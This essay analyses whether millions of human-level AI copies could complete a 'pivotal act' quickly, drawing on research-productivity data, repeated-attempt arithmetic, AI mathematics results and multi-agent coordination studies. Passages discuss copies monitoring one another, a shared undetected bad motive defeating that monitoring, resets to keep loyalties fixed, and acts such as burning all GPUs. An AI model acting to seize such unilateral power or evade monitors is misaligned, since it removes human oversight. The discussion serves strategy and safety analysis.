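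Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this the "stepping on toes" effect. Some duplication is accidental, as when two researchers independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, and some is deliberate, as when firms race for a patent that only one can win. Jones and Williams derive a plausible lower bound for λ of about 0.5 from studies of how much industries gain from research spending. They also mention an estimate of about 0.2 but doubt it because it relies on patent counts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for AI researchers. A millionfold increase in research effort would count as about 32,000-fold at 0.75 but only 16-fold at 0.2.

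Running copies faster largely avoids this penalty. If every copy runs twice as fast, the whole project does two months of thinking in one, including the time copies spend reading each other's results. Apart from any waiting, the rate of progress doubles whatever λ is. By this measure, Dean's 1,000 fast copies would outperform his 440,000 slow ones only if λ were below about 0.56.

Duplicated work also has little effect on the example project's total time. Suppose a thousand people, with their usual amount of duplication, would need ten years for the divisible part. A million copies at 30 times human speed would finish it in three hours if the larger number of workers added no duplication, in four days if λ were 0.5, and in a month if λ were 0.2. These differences barely change a total of more than three years. λ matters much more for a project with a thousand times as much divisible work.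 The same copies would need four months for that work with no added duplication, and more than ten years if λ were 0.5.

### What research on research has measured

Research can also slow down because the remaining ideas are harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures how much growth each unit of research effort produces. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The paper adds up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers, then divides the total by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have paid for. Between 1971 and 2014, that number rose 18-fold while chips improved at a steady 35% a year. The paper's most conservative method gives an 8-fold rise.

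Bloom and colleagues found similar declines almost everywhere they looked. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and by about 10% a year on average across firms. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

These figures are calculated with λ set to 1, which attributes the whole decline to ideas getting harder to find. A lower λ would mean that part of the decline comes from researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, the 18-fold increase in chip researchers counts as only about a fourfold increase in effective effort, so finding the next improvement became about four times harder rather than 18 times. Organising AI copies better might reduce duplication, but the remaining discoveries would still be harder because earlier researchers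 have already made the easy ones.

A pivotal act needs only a fixed set of results, so exponential growth doesn't have to continue forever, and the difficulty of any later results doesn't matter. But a plan that depends on pushing a mature technology far beyond where it is now requires more work than the technology's history suggests. If the trend in chip research continued, the researchers of 2014 would need about 250 years to make the next 43 years' worth of improvement. Estimates of S and P based on how long the last advance took would therefore be several times too low.

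### Would copies duplicate less?

These estimates all come from human science, and it isn't obvious which way copies would differ. Members of a single project don't race each other for patents. New copies can start with everything the project knows and share code and experiment records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when machines replace humans. A growing human field may also have to hire less talented people, while each new copy is as able as the existing ones.

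But copies of the same model are likely to have the same ideas. In Trammell's example, quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but today's AI teams are much less varied. Communication between copies also adds overhead.

The speed of the expansion is another problem. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication to be worse when a field doubles its research within a year than when it grows gradually. A project that switched all its chips to one goal would multiply the workforce on that goal in a day, and most of the copies would have to start before anyone knew which parts of the problem were worth working on.

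Nobody has seen a research field grow a millionfold, so any exponent for that many copies is an extrapolation. A constant exponent can't hold at the extreme, because it implies that enough engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI researchers might do the most divisible tasks first, leaving work that is harder to divide for each additional researcher. In that case, an exponent measured on a small team would be too high for a large one.

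According to Trammell, the question has barely been studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Fixing the time helps distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem itself. Such an experiment would be cheap compared with the mathematics run OpenAI has already done, and it would be better evidence about a pivotal project than any figure from the history of American industry.

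### Whether anyone finds the idea

The time formula assumes that ten years of sequential thinking will produce an answer. A real team could spend those ten years on the wrong approach, and running it 30 times faster would only make it fail sooner.

The length of S also depends on who is thinking. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on how intelligence affects productivity, illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour. One solver finds how far the fly travels before they meet by adding up the infinite series of its trips. Another notices that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly must have covered 15 miles. The essay points out that such differences compound in a large project. A worker whose plan has twice as many steps, and who takes twice as long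 over each, needs four times as long overall. Fast copies could easily make up for that, but it is less clear that they could make up for never thinking of a step at all.

The standard growth models have the same gap, because they add up research effort as if all of it were interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that this assumption implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and his own model divides research into many tasks that all have to be done. It separates the share of tasks AI can do from the amount of work AI can supply.

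If AI can do 90% of the tasks and people do the rest, unlimited copies would raise research output at most about 370-fold. If AI can do only half the tasks, the limit is sixfold. Both figures use Tadepalli's estimate of how well progress on one task can make up for a shortage on another. They are higher than the limits Amdahl's law would give, because abundant work on some tasks partly compensates for scarce work on others. But people or copies must be able to do every task at least slowly. If some share of the tasks can't be done at all, output in the model is zero, however many copies work on the rest.

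## Many attempts in place of one better idea

A million copies can look for a crucial insight that a project lacks, and only one of them needs to find it. If the successful attempt can be recognised, the number of attempts can partly make up for the lack of a better mind.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

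chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts | 100 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When p is small, the chance that at least one copy has the idea depends almost entirely on n multiplied by p. Using a model that is ten times as likely to have the idea therefore helps about as much as running ten times as many copies. If p is zero, adding copies doesn't help.

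A project can also make attempts one after another. Suppose a serious attempt takes a month of thinking at human speed. A copy running 30 times as fast makes one attempt a day, so a million copies would make about 90 million attempts during a three-month lead. They would almost certainly find an idea if each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, but would have only a 9% chance of success if the odds per attempt were one in a billion.

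A hard problem usually needs more than one idea. Suppose a solution combines three ideas, and an attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each. If the project can test only the finished solution, each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding all three at once. If it can recognise each idea separately, 5,000 attempts at each are enough to find it 99% of the time, so the project needs about 15,000 attempts instead of several billion. Many copies are therefore much better at finding several moderately hard ideas than a single very hard one, as long as they can test each idea separately.

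The formula also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that if people could work out how to do a pivotal act, they would have done it already. If people have made a thousand serious attempts at a problem and all have failed, the chance of success per attempt could still easily be one in a thousand, because a thousand attempts at those odds all fail 37% of the time. At least one of a million copies would then be almost certain to succeed. But we would also see a thousand failures if the chance were zero.

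### Shared blind spots

Copies of one model have the same training and the same habits of thought, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no copy would ever think of the idea. The project's chance of success is then half of what the formula gives, and no number of copies can raise it above 50%. More generally, if the chance that no copy would ever think of the idea is b, the project's chance of success cannot exceed 1 − b.

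This makes an average success rate a poor guide to what more attempts would achieve. A model that succeeds once in every million attempts, averaged across a set of problems, might have a one-in-a-million chance on every problem, in which case a million attempts at each would solve about 63% of them. Or it might have a one-in-a-thousand chance on one problem in a thousand and no chance on the rest. The average is the same, but a million attempts at each problem would solve only 0.1% of them.

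In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* by having a model try to fix bugs in real software, where existing tests could show whether a fix worked. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each, which was more than the 43% that the best system at the time fixed with one attempt.

The model's chance of success seems to have varied widely between bugs. If it had a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug per attempt, then by the formula it would have fixed 82% of them within ten attempts and practically all within 250. But 44% remained unfixed after 250 attempts, so its chance on many of them must have been tiny or zero.

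A project could mix different models to reduce its blind spots, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each of two models has a 50% chance of being blind to an idea, using both would raise the project's maximum chance of finding it from 50% to 75%, provided their blind spots were unrelated. With errors this similar, the maximum would probably be well below 75%.

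It may help more to give copies of the same model different tasks. A project can have some copies assume that a conjecture is true and others that it is false, or give each copy different literature to read. This can lead a copy to ideas it would not have tried from the usual starting point.

### Recognising the right answer

A million attempts produce up to a million answers, so the project also needs a reliable way to check them that takes little work per answer. Suppose one answer is right, and the check accepts one wrong answer in a thousand. About a thousand wrong answers will pass along with the right one. A second check with the same error rate would leave only about one wrong answer if its errors were independent of the first check's. But if copies of the same model did both checks, the second might accept most of the wrong answers that the first accepted.

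Brown and colleagues saw this problem when they gave a small model mathematics questions and had no automatic test to pick out the right answer. As they went from 100 attempts per question to 10,000, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from about 80% to over 95%. But choosing the most common answer, or the one a scoring model rated highest, gave the right result only about 40% of the time, and the extra attempts hardly improved that.

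Human experts are too slow to check the answers. If an expert needed an hour for each one, a million answers would take 500 working years. A search with more attempts is also more likely to turn up answers that exploit flaws in the check. If a checking program has a bug, for example, some of the million answers may pass only because of it.

Formal proof comes closest to the ideal check. When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, volunteers certified it within about a day without understanding the argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the four checks this required. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved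 exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof-checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the steps.

The volunteers also guarded against the possibility that the proof exploited a flaw in the checkers. They ran the checks on an exported file that could not execute any malicious code hidden in the original. Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved, assuming only set theory, never to accept a false proof. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that compiling the original code took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. That costs very little compared with paying experts to read 17 million lines.

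Few parts of a pivotal act can be checked this well. A copy can run a program to see whether an attack on a computer system works, and a simulator can catch many faults in a chip design. But a project can't test a treaty a million times or secretly practise burning all GPUs. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that its methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He added that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI.

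### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

By 2026, AI companies were making large numbers of attempts at unsolved problems. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September is the best-documented example. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point at which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000.

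OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few others. They divided the agents into groups of different sizes. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

The official problem has four versions. A and B state that the fluid's motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it, while C and D state that the motion can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. Buckmaster and Alpöge later showed that the motion can break down even without a force, so the agents working on A and B were looking for a proof that doesn't exist. If OpenAI had put every agent on A and B, adding more agents would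 not have helped.

The researchers also gave the agents some problems thought to be easier. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that such a fluid can develop a singularity with no outside force. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that Navier–Stokes was now their most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to that version.

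OpenAI had encouraged the groups to try different approaches. The researchers later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that solved the problem ran about 10,000 agents at once and used prompts of this kind. It found a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the agents working on the problem had sent 2.7 million messages. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

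The proof establishes versions C and D. It starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth force, producing a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti. The central region shrinks and speeds up without limit, but its energy stays finite. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's executives, solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", which is in line with the estimate from public token prices.

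### What did the work

The agents in the winning group read each other's messages and built on results from other groups, so the run was closer to a few attempts by very large teams than to the 10,000 independent attempts the formula describes. Sharing insights raises each team's chance of success but also makes the teams more alike, which is probably why OpenAI let the groups work separately at first.

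The better model may well have mattered more than the number of agents. OpenAI launched the effort partly because the new model was so much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The Euler result also suggests that the model didn't need many agents, since fewer than 100 settled a famous question in two days. Together they did at most 5,000 hours of work, whereas 10,000 agents running for 88 hours would do 880,000.

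OpenAI published no comparison that could settle this. It could have given the Navier–Stokes problem to 100 agents running the new model and to 10,000 running GPT-6 Astra. If the 100 had succeeded, it would mean the additional agents in the actual run mostly saved time. If the 10,000 weaker agents had failed even with much more time, that would suggest more agents could not replace a better model on this problem.

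The researchers made few decisions during the run, but those decisions were important. They chose the problems, assigned the two sides of the question to separate groups, recognised what the Euler result meant and decided when to share insights. A copy as able as a good research director could presumably have made the same choices, but the run doesn't test this because the researchers made them all.

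The agents also started from a field in which mathematicians had recently made a lot of progress. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a promising way to build singularities, which the mathematician Terence Tao explained in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). They start with a smooth flow and add a small, rapidly varying correction. The existing flow amplifies this correction exponentially, so it takes over just before the singularity is due, while the outside force hardly has to change. They then add another correction that varies even faster, and so on. In the limit, the flow becomes singular but the force stays smooth.

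Alpöge and Buckmaster, with a lot of help from AI, extended this method to the Euler equations with an outside force. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that the method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes too, so at least one leading expert already thought the problem was close to a solution. OpenAI says that its proofs differ significantly from Alpöge and Buckmaster's, so its agents may have made little use of the method. Even so, each attempt at a problem that experts expect to solve soon probably has a reasonable chance of success.

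The rumours also helped, because they suggested that the problem could be solved and was worth millions of dollars of computing. They turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster's Euler result, not Navier–Stokes. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI had started work after hearing about his and Alpöge's unpublished research. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that research before it was published.

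On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity without any outside force. This is stronger than OpenAI's result, in which the agents could choose a force that helped to cause the singularity. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, described the new proof's strategy as one of the expected paths to such a result. It starts with a computer-generated flow that nearly satisfies the equations and keeps repeating its pattern on smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists close to it.

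Buckmaster and Alpöge, two mathematicians making heavy use of AI, went further than OpenAI's 10,000 agents had gone ten weeks earlier. That counts against the idea that a huge number of agents was necessary. But the two had more time and could study OpenAI's published proof. Both results relied on strong models and on people who knew how to direct them, so we can't infer much from the comparison about what copies could do without such people.

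The need for human direction seems to be shrinking. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. On many open problems, the model apparently no longer needed a mathematician to steer it, though each result may have taken more than one attempt, because a single prompt can set off a long search.

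### Whether volume replaced insight in the Riemann proof

In March 2026 Tao said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. In October he said that AI still couldn't touch it and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge and Claude completed their proof about five weeks later. The neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls Tao's remarks in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*.

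Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable paper. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The amount of code and the lack of an explanation do not show that the AI simply produced an enormous volume of mathematics until some of it worked.

Zador makes a version of this case by comparing Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than any person could. In his view, finding a proof means searching through an enormous number of chains of reasoning, and an AI that has read the literature of every field can search more of these chains. He used Claude to map five proofs, sorting their steps into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, the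 most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields.

The map came from an automatic analysis based largely on file names, and Zador warns that he is not a mathematician. The proof may also look unusually broad because its code had to include many tools that Mathlib lacked. But even if the measurements are right, the comparison with Deep Blue doesn't work very well. If an argument has 100 steps and ten plausible options at each, it has 10¹⁰⁰ possible paths, far too many for any computer to try. Claude must have been very good at judging which paths were worth following, which we would call insight in a mathematician.

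The 17 million lines are also the length of the proof, not of the search. A searcher can try a billion ideas and end up with a one-page proof, or follow one good idea through thousands of pages of routine detail. Jay reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code, while the rest builds the tools it uses. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version ran to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge bet that most of it was unnecessary, and admitted that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 pages was a joke.

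He seems to have been right. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a new version of the proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves exactly the same five theorems and that six proof-checkers accepted it. Shortening the proof took a complete rewrite; according to Jay, volunteers using automatic tools had cut only about 8% of the original, and their version never compiled. At Alpöge's corrected ratio of pages to code, the short version would be roughly 300 pages, although its code is probably denser.

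The proof also seems to have recognisable ideas at its centre. Mathematicians long ago proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, constructs a function that is zero at every point to be counted. Each zero has high multiplicity, meaning that many of the function's derivatives are zero there too. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, counted with multiplicity, so there can't be too many points.

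This argument does not carry over directly to the primes, because nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge wrote in his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, that he and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain would imitate one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested that the chain have √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

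That sounds much more like insight than brute force. It may be the kind of new connection that Tao had said the problem would probably need. But Alpöge works for the company that made Claude, and other mathematicians can't yet say how much of the proof depends on this idea. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate about sums over primes and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the final result. Attempts to explain the proof have so far not fully explained the estimate. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces it to thirteen statements that aren't proved outright, and *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved.

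If mathematicians eventually reduce the estimate to a few ideas that they can explain to each other, then the proof contained an insight all along that was hard to see. If it still needs hundreds of pages of unrelated cases after years of study, the result will owe more to the volume of work. The first outcome looks more likely because the proof shrank so much within a week. Experts have also unpacked an earlier AI proof, of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

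Either way, the ideas came over time. Mowshowitz describes a timeline from 6 October to 16 November, and Alpöge wrote that Claude amazed him in this way tens of times. Alpöge had chosen the problem and steered Claude towards the right analogy before it surpassed him. This resembles the chain of separately testable ideas that best suits repeated attempts. A group of human-level copies might find such a chain, provided each idea is within their reach and they can tell when they have found it.

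But a project couldn't easily know this in advance. A week before the proof, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution around 2035. Mowshowitz describes Claude giving a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and calling anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If forecasts can be this wrong about the most famous problem in mathematics, a project can't expect to know whether each attempt at its own problem has a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

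The project would learn only slowly from failure. Suppose it starts with even odds that each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the idea or that the model can't find it at all. After a million failures, there would still be a 27% chance that the model could find the idea, and after three million, about 5%. A million copies making one attempt a day would reach three million failures in three days. If checking each attempt takes a month-long experiment, the copies would have to run a million experiments at once to learn as much in three months.

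## How copies coordinate and what it costs

Copies can search for an idea largely alone, but to carry out a plan they have to divide up the work, pass on results and agree on what to do next. A project with a million copies would be about the size of a large army. In coordinating, copies of one model have several advantages over human employees and a few problems that employees don't have.

### What copies can do that employees can't

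Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered computer emulations of human brains, which an owner could copy, save and delete like any other software. He argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he made the same argument about intelligent software in general.

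The simplest advantage is that an organisation has to train a worker only once. In Shulman's scenario, the owner of an emulation saves it when it is rested, briefed and not yet bored, starts a copy for each short task, and then deletes the copy. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer job, the owner would save a new version after the worker had learned the job. Language models already work a little like this. Every copy starts from the same weights, and a project can save the text in one copy's context and start a thousand more copies with it, so that they have all read the same specification.

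Training could also improve. Shulman suggested teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them, and using the best as the template for the next generation. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) illustrates the power of pooled experience with self-driving vehicles, since what one car encounters on the road can help train them all. Under a human-level ceiling, these methods could not produce a better mind than the best human one, but they could spread the best copy's skills to all the others.

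Copies of a saved version also begin with the same loyalties, and the owner can put that version through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations before copying it. Their loyalties might diverge as their experiences differ, so members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies. Shulman imagined a government staffing a whole police force or bureaucracy this way. He also imagined two countries that distrust each other enforcing a treaty with joint teams of inspectors. Because the inspectors would regularly revert to their saved state, they could search a country without remembering its secrets afterward.

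Resetting a copy erases whatever it has learned but not written down. Identical motives are an advantage only if they are the right ones. If the saved version has a bad motive that the tests miss, every copy has it, including the copies assigned to watch the others.

Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, considers AI that developers train rather than scanned brains. He points out that humans took over the world from the chimpanzees because millions of them learned from each other over generations, not because any one human was clever enough to do it alone. He expects developers to copy a general AI many times and let the copies share what they find, and he calls the whole group a collective AGI. People can speak only a small part of what they think, but copies could exchange data at whatever rate their developers allow. They could also redesign the rules they work by. Ngo thinks such rules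 help solve problems, as a good debate format helps settle which claims are true.

He is less sure that the members would want the same things. He expects a collective to be less goal-directed than a single AI of equal intelligence, because its members may have conflicting goals. Even exact copies can have conflicting goals if each copy's goal refers to itself. For example, two copies that each want to finish "my assignment" conflict if there are only enough chips for one.

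Training a group to work together is also harder than training one AI. When thousands of copies succeed or fail as a group, it is hard to tell which copies were responsible. A copy that tries out a new skill may get in the others' way at first, and if the group's results suffer, it learns to stop trying. Ngo thinks this would matter most if developers train one AI by itself and then copy it, as a project in a hurry probably would.

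Ngo also claims that doubling the size of one person's brain would add far more intelligence than giving that person an ordinary colleague, because the parts of a single mind have developed together and fit each other closely. He offers no measurement, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one. If he is right, a collective always wastes some of its thinking power. Under the human-level ceiling, nobody can build the larger mind, so a project can only try to waste less. Ngo is fairly optimistic about that, since he thinks coordination rules are much easier to improve than brains.

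### Who talks to whom

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is about 50 million for 10,000 agents and 500 billion for a million. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, compare this to the problem Fred Brooks described in software projects, where adding people can make a team less productive. They note that the formula counts possible links, not messages sent. But if every agent may message every other, the group can easily produce more messages than its members can handle, so large groups need a hierarchy.

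Suppose each coordinator manages ten agents, each higher coordinator manages ten coordinators, and so on up to a single coordinator at the top.

| Workers | Possible pairs | Layers of coordinators | Coordinators | Links in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 2 | 11 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 4 | 1,111 | 11,110 |
| 1 million | 500 billion | 6 | 111,111 | 1,111,110 |

The hierarchy needs one coordinator for every nine workers, whatever its size, and adds little delay. If the coordinators at each layer take an hour to read their reports and pass on a summary, a discovery reaches the top of a 10,000-worker project in about four hours and the top of a million-worker project in about six.

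The main drawback of coordinating through summaries is the information they leave out. If every coordinator condenses ten reports into one of the same length, the top coordinator reads a thousandth of what 10,000 workers reported, or a hundred-thousandth of what a million workers reported. To reach the top, an important detail must be included in three successive summaries in the smaller project and five in the larger one. If each coordinator has a 90% chance of recognising that the detail matters, it reaches the top 73% of the time with 10,000 workers and 59% of the time with a million.

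Those percentages hold only if the coordinators judge independently, and copies of one model don't. A detail that the first coordinator finds important will probably seem important to the next one too, so it is more likely to reach the top. But details of a kind that the model habitually overlooks will be dropped at the first step, no matter how many workers report them. A searchable archive of everything the copies have written would help, especially since copies read so quickly, but a copy has to suspect that there is something to find before it will search.

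The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run seem to have exchanged messages roughly as often, for the amount of thinking they did, as people in an ordinary office. They sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens (about 36,000 words) of work. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would take an hour and a half to think through that many words, while an agent at the run's average speed took about 20 minutes.

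If 10,000 agents sent all these messages, they sent only about one for every 18 possible pairs of agents. OpenAI doesn't say how many agents received each message, but they can hardly all have received every one. At 100 tokens per message, each agent would have had to read 270 million tokens, about twenty times as many as it wrote. On the other problems in the same effort, the agents sent only one message per 77,000 tokens. The agents on the problem that OpenAI solved therefore sent more messages per token, although this may simply be because OpenAI moved so many agents onto it.

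### What tests of agent teams have found

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of teams and single agents so far. It covers 260 combinations of model, task set and way of organising the agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and computing budget, so the members of a team had to share the computing that a single agent had to itself.

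The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned work and checked results. In decentralised teams, all the agents debated with each other. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team, relative to single agent | Worst kind of team, relative to single agent |
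|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely. The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One agent could study the news about a merger, another the company's official filings and a third the effect on its operations, and the coordinator could combine their findings. With a coordinator, the success rate on these questions rose from 35% to 63%.

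Most of the Minecraft tasks are short, and their steps have to be done in order. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used up tokens they needed for planning. Amdahl's law says that extra workers can't speed up steps that must be done in order, but here they also did harm.

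Kim and colleagues also found that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams but only 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures use records of what the agents did to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Failure rates differed much less, at 63% for independent teams, 54% for centralised teams and 53% for single agents. The independent teams had nobody to compare their agents' answers, so it is not surprising that mistakes got through. A project would still be foolish to combine the work of thousands of copies without checking it.

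The most statistically robust result was that using a team stopped helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks alone. That is encouraging for a pivotal project, whose hardest tasks are presumably ones that a single copy usually fails. But a low single-agent success rate doesn't guarantee that a team will help, as the command-line tasks show.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of copies, because all the agents in each team ran on the same model. Between one and eight agents discussed a question for three rounds. Each agent read everything the others had said so far, and the first agent then wrote the final answer. Adding agents made the answers worse from the start with small models, but with larger ones accuracy tended to rise at first and then fall as agents were added.

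The fall in accuracy might have come from longer discussions being harder to follow, not from the number of agents, so Li and colleagues added meaningless filler to give every team the same amount to read. One model's accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. However, they used only 17 questions per subject and ran each three times, so the fall from four agents to eight comes to four answers out of 51. In a separate debate format, accuracy on the same subject fell from 75% with five agents to 50% with six, which looks more like noise than an effect of team size. The stronger finding is that on difficult competition mathematics, one copy reasoning step by step did far better than the discussion groups, because discussion broke up a chain of reasoning that one copy could have held together.

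Wu and colleagues tested teams of up to 32 agents, which built web applications such as an online shop and a library system. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, and beyond that size total token use grew faster than the number of agents. This result doesn't show whether the larger teams built better applications or built them sooner. They then designed a team in which a coordinator assigns specialised roles and relays most messages. This team matched existing systems on quality and token use but took longer. For a project with a three-month lead, the extra time would matter more than token use.

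### From nine agents to ten thousand

None of these experiments resembles a pivotal project very closely, and the biggest difference is the token budget. A team in Kim and colleagues' study had about 4,800 tokens per task on average. Split evenly, that would give four agents 1,200 tokens each, but 10,000 agents only about half a token each. OpenAI's agents each produced about 13 million tokens, thousands of times the budget of an entire team in the study.

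Tests on short tasks also overstate the overhead of communication on long ones. The centralised teams sent roughly one message for every 440 tokens of work, about a hundred times as often as OpenAI's agents did. Colleagues help more by reporting finished work than by interrupting every minute. Kim and colleagues derive a formula from their measurements in which the number of turns a team takes grows faster than the number of agents. Extended to 10,000 agents, it would predict about 21 million turns for the sort of task that one agent finishes in seven turns. Nobody would organise a large group that way, so we can't learn much about large groups from the formula.

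Giving each arrangement the same token budget is the right way to find out which uses tokens best. But a project with a short lead might have more copies than it can use, because much of its remaining work has to happen in order. For that project, finishing a month earlier would be worth wasting half its tokens. It may also need a team, since one copy couldn't do millions of working years of work within the project's lead or fit it all in its context.

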